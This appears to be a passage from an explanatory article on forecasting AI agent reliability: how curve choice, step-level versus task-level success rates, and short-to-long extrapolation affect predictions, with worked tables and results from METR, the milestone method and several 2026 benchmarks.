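The choice of curve makes little difference to forecasts for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but it can change forecasts for very short or very long tasks by a factor of ten or more. Forecasts based on single-step success rates can be wrong by tens of percentage points in either direction.

### One agent, five curves

Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. The table extrapolates from that one fact, using a constant hazard, two Weibull curves and two versions of METR's logistic curve:

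| Curve | Success at 4 hours | Success at 24 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | practically 0 | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 9% | practically 0 | 17 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 20% | 0.9% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 20% | 4% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 0.85 | 24% | 6% | 12 minutes | 16 seconds |

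With a constant hazard, the predicted success rate is the lowest of the five for tasks longer than an hour and the highest for shorter tasks. All five curves pass through 50% at one hour, so a curve that falls more slowly as tasks get longer from there also has to rise more slowly as they get shorter.

METR's curve is log-logistic, meaning that it is logistic in the logarithm of task length. The β in the table assumes natural logarithms. Zhao uses base 2 for the same curve, so the slope is the change in the log-odds of success per doubling of length, and divides that slope by ln 2 to get β. METR's average divisor of 1.8 for the odds per doubling corresponds to a base-2 slope of 0.59 and a β of 0.85. Mistaking 0.59 for β would give a 99% horizon of 1.4 seconds instead of 16.

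The curves differ on short tasks because the chance of failure there is roughly a power of the task's length. It is close to (t/h)^β on the logistic curve and 0.69 × (t/h)^κ on the Weibull curve, where h is the 50% horizon. To halve the failure rate, a task must be half as long if the exponent is 1, but less than a third as long if it is 0.6. Going from 50% failure to 1% takes between five and six halvings, and the difference compounds with each one. On long tasks, success on the logistic curve with β = 1 eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, while success on the Weibull curve falls much faster. At 100 hours, this logistic curve gives 1% success and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 0.002%.

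### The 99% horizon

In the table, the 99% horizon is 12 times as long on the logistic curve with β = 1 as on the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Ord reports a ratio of about 20 for the curves fitted to METR's data. The ratio is very sensitive to the fit. Lowering κ from 0.60 to 0.56 would raise it from 12 to about 20. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

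The uncertainty is much smaller at lower success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the alternative curves that METR tried gave 50% horizons within a factor of about 1.5 of one another and 80% horizons within a factor of 2. A factor of 20 in the 99% horizon is 4.3 doublings. If horizons doubled every six months, two forecasters who disagreed only about the curve would differ by just over two years on when an agent could do a given task 99% of the time.

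Easy tasks could help decide between the curves. On 36-second tasks, the logistic curve with β = 1 predicts a 1% failure rate, and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 predicts 4.3%. In a test of 200 such tasks, the agent would fail about two or about nine, a difference that would usually be enough to choose between these two curves. The 200 tasks would all have to be different, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome, but METR's whole collection has only 228 tasks of all lengths. Showing that an agent is highly reliable takes more tasks. To show with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than 1 in 100 tasks of a certain length, a tester needs about 300 tasks without a failure, and to show that it fails fewer than 1 in 10,000, about 30,000.

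Even a clear result might not carry over to longer tasks, because agents sometimes fail trivial tasks for reasons unrelated to length. One of METR's alternatives caps success at 99.5%, even on the shortest tasks. With that cap, the 99% horizon on the logistic curve with β = 1 drops from 36 seconds to 18, and there is no 99.9% horizon.

A forecaster also has to say what the success rate refers to. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss (2026) that separates success on a task of typical difficulty from average success over all tasks of the same length. This distinction alone moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Zhao also cites work by Merlet Echavarría (2026) on the task length at which an agent succeeds on all four of four attempts half of the time. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, or about 25 minutes for the one-hour agent. Under a constant hazard,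 it would be four times shorter, or 15 minutes.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Raising the average step accuracy to the power of the number of steps gives too low a forecast if clustered errors dominate and too high a forecast if a few hard steps do. Two benchmarks with almost the same average show how little it determines. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tests agents on office work in healthcare, and *FACET* (2026) generates tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The last column gives the number of equally hard, independent subtasks that would connect the two success rates:

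| Test | Subtasks or checks passed | Whole tasks completed | Implied number of subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealthAdminBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 51.9% | 6 |
| *HealthAdminBench*, Claude Opus 4.6's computer-use version | 78.4% | 36.3% | 4 |
| *FACET* | 89.4% | 20.9% | 14 |

The *FACET* tasks may simply have more checks. But the first two rows are for the same benchmark, and no single number of subtasks fits both. Applying the 6 subtasks inferred from the first row to the second would give a forecast of 23% instead of 36%.

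Multiplying the success rates of the specific subtasks in each chain accounts for uneven difficulty. The forecasts Wan and colleagues made this way were almost exact on average for chains of two subtasks, at 84.3% against an observed 84.4%, but 33 percentage points too low for chains of 20. On the long chains, the models passed only 4% and 18% of the time in two of the nine simulated worlds. In nearly all of the failures there, they did all the work correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. The success rate in the other seven worlds was about 92%, calculated from the published counts. The average forecast of 41% would have been far too low for those seven worlds and too high for the other two.

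Multiplying success rates can also give too low a forecast when a task has more than one solution. Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed the *milestone method* to estimate how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task that it almost never completes in testing. Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had passed all the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. When success required passing every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated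 success. The agents had found routes that skipped milestones, even though the researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks.

*Imaging-101* (2026), a test of coding agents on scientific imaging, shows the same kind of error. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the tasks. It got both the plan and the program modules right on only 7 of 57 tasks (a total inferred from the percentages), so it could have completed at most 12% if success had required both. It completed 5 of those 7, but also 3 of the 22 on which both were wrong. The paper attributes those 3 successes to the agent reflecting on its work and repairing it.

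Underestimates matter most when the test is meant to show that an agent is safe. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden condition decides both of a task's milestones, like the shared coin toss. If the condition holds 1% of the time, the agent completes the task 1% of the time, but multiplying the two milestones' success rates gives 0.01%.

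The forecast also depends on how much progress a failure erases. In Phuong and colleagues' tests, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures rest on the assumption that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which can't be checked with these tests.

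### When better steps leave the task unsolved

Consider a task with 99 ordinary steps and one hard step, all independent and all necessary. In the first three rows of this table, the model improves only on the ordinary steps:

| Accuracy of ordinary steps | Accuracy of the hard step | Average accuracy | Forecast from the average | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 98.1% | 15% | 4% |
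| 99.5% | 10% | 98.6% | 25% | 6% |
| 99.75% | 10% | 98.9% | 32% | 8% |
| 99.75% | 90% | 99.7% | 71% | 70% |

Between the first row and the third, the error rate on ordinary steps falls by three quarters, and the forecast more than doubles. Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, the length at 50% success should grow from 36 steps to 60. Actual success on this task stays below 10% until the hard step improves. When it does, the average rises by only 0.8 percentage points, but success rises ninefold. A forecaster who relied on the average would expect steady progress at first and then miss the jump.

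The last row also shows that a forecast can be right for a task on which it was badly wrong before. If a forecast based on the average matches today's results, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will match the next model's results.

Fixing one hard step may not help if other steps also fail. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents write software for seven stages of research on fruit flies, from tracking the flies in video to testing whether a genetic change affected how they walked. No agent passed the tracking stage. When two agents had to build the whole pipeline, they failed the final statistical stage in all six runs. The researchers then replaced the agents' tracking results with correct ones, and the final stage still failed all six times. When they supplied correct results for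 every earlier stage, it passed three times. With so few runs the rates are rough, but several stages evidently limited the result, and a forecast that treated tracking as the only bottleneck would have been wrong.

### From short tasks to long ones

Zhao's experiments show how wrong a forecast based on short tasks can be when the same steps become harder inside a longer task. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The first experiment used 100 chains, with eight runs of each chain at each length. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when those steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Squaring the 24-step success rate of 87% gives a forecast of 76% for 48 steps, but Zhao's published estimates imply that the model got all 48 right in at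 most 22% of runs.

In a later experiment with different sampling settings, the extra errors came mostly at the end of the steps that the short and long tasks shared. On steps 19 to 24, the model failed 1.8% of the time when the task stopped at step 24 and 13.4% when it went on to step 48. A further experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. This difficulty was absent from the short task, so a curve fitted to short tasks could not have allowed for it.

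*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports an even sharper break in a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with 2 or 4 links and succeeded 87% of the time with 8. At a constant step accuracy, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 links, but its actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% with 8 links to zero with 16, where the same calculation gives 45%. Two weaker models did better with 16 links than with 8, so individual figures are noisy. Across all the study's tasks, geometric decay, the pattern of the independent-step model, fit best of three shapes in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high and then dropped abruptly.

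Long tasks can also contain kinds of work that short tasks lack. In the fruit-fly study, agents working on the whole pipeline had to keep track of the requirements of several stages at once. Nearly half of the model files they submitted for two of the stages did not follow the required format, an error that did not occur when they worked on one stage at a time. Agents working on the whole pipeline also wrote simpler solutions, for example by training their networks for less time.

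Results on short tasks provide little information about rare difficulties, even those that could occur in short tasks. Suppose an agent completes 50 one-hour tasks, none of which includes a certain kind of step that it can't do. If such steps occur at random, the forecaster can be 95% confident that they occur less than about 0.06 times per hour. At that rate, a 40-hour task would have only a 9% chance of containing none. The short-task results are therefore consistent with anything from no effect on the long task to a failure rate of about 90% from this cause alone.

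### What a forecaster can do

Since more than one curve fits the data, a forecaster can report the results of several. For the one-hour agent, they give a success rate of 6–24% on four-hour tasks and a 99% horizon of 3–52 seconds. The success-rate range is narrow enough to be useful for some decisions. The horizon range mostly shows that a 99% horizon calculated from a 50% horizon is unreliable, and the only good substitute is to test the agent at the task length and success rate that matter.

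The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster averages before or after extrapolating. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports a mean step accuracy of 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61 to the power of 8 is 2%, and to the power of 100 it is practically zero. The published figures could be averages of separate forecasts for each model and task, since a few nearly perfect combinations would keep such an average high. In that case, the figures combine pairings that almost always succeed with others that almost always fail, and don't predict the success rate of either group.

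A forecast from steps multiplies survival factors, so each step should be tested from a state that the agent itself has reached without error. Liu and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over separately prepared inputs may not hold for the states that earlier stages produce. Højmark and colleagues met this requirement by starting each milestone from a random choice of the agent's own runs that had passed the previous one. This method can also give a more precise estimate with less work. For example, if a task has ten milestones, each with a survival factor of 0.6, the agent completes it 0.6% of the time. The typical error in the estimated success rate is about 40% of its value with 1,000 complete runs, but about 26% with 100 runs at each milestone, each covering only a tenth of the task.

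Results for a later step should include the number of runs that reached it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, describes a test of whether agents reuse information they found earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this mainly because, in most of its failures, it had never found the information. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend reporting results separately by task length, with the number of runs in each group, so that the many early steps don't hide poor results on the few late ones.

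Extra tests are most useful on the steps that seem hardest. If an agent passes a necessary step in 10 of 100 attempts from correct states, the 95% interval for that step is 5–18%, so the whole task is very unlikely to succeed more than 18% of the time. No number of further tests on easy steps would limit the forecast as much. Repeating the same test on each new model would also show when the pass rate on the bottleneck step starts to change, which barely affected the average in the worked example.

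Finally, a forecaster can hide the longest tasks, fit the curves to the rest and see how well they predict the hidden results. For Qwen2.5-72B, a fit to chains of up to 8 links would have predicted the result at 16 links badly. METR's comparison of curves is a weaker test of extrapolation to longer tasks, because METR left out one family of tasks and the rest mostly still covered the same lengths.

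Forecasts about future models need a similar test over time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on the past results of 38 models, then used one to predict agents' scores. It forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and agents with simple supporting software 54%. Testing against past results can show whether a trend in average scores has been reliable, but it can't reveal a bottleneck that none of the past tasks contained.
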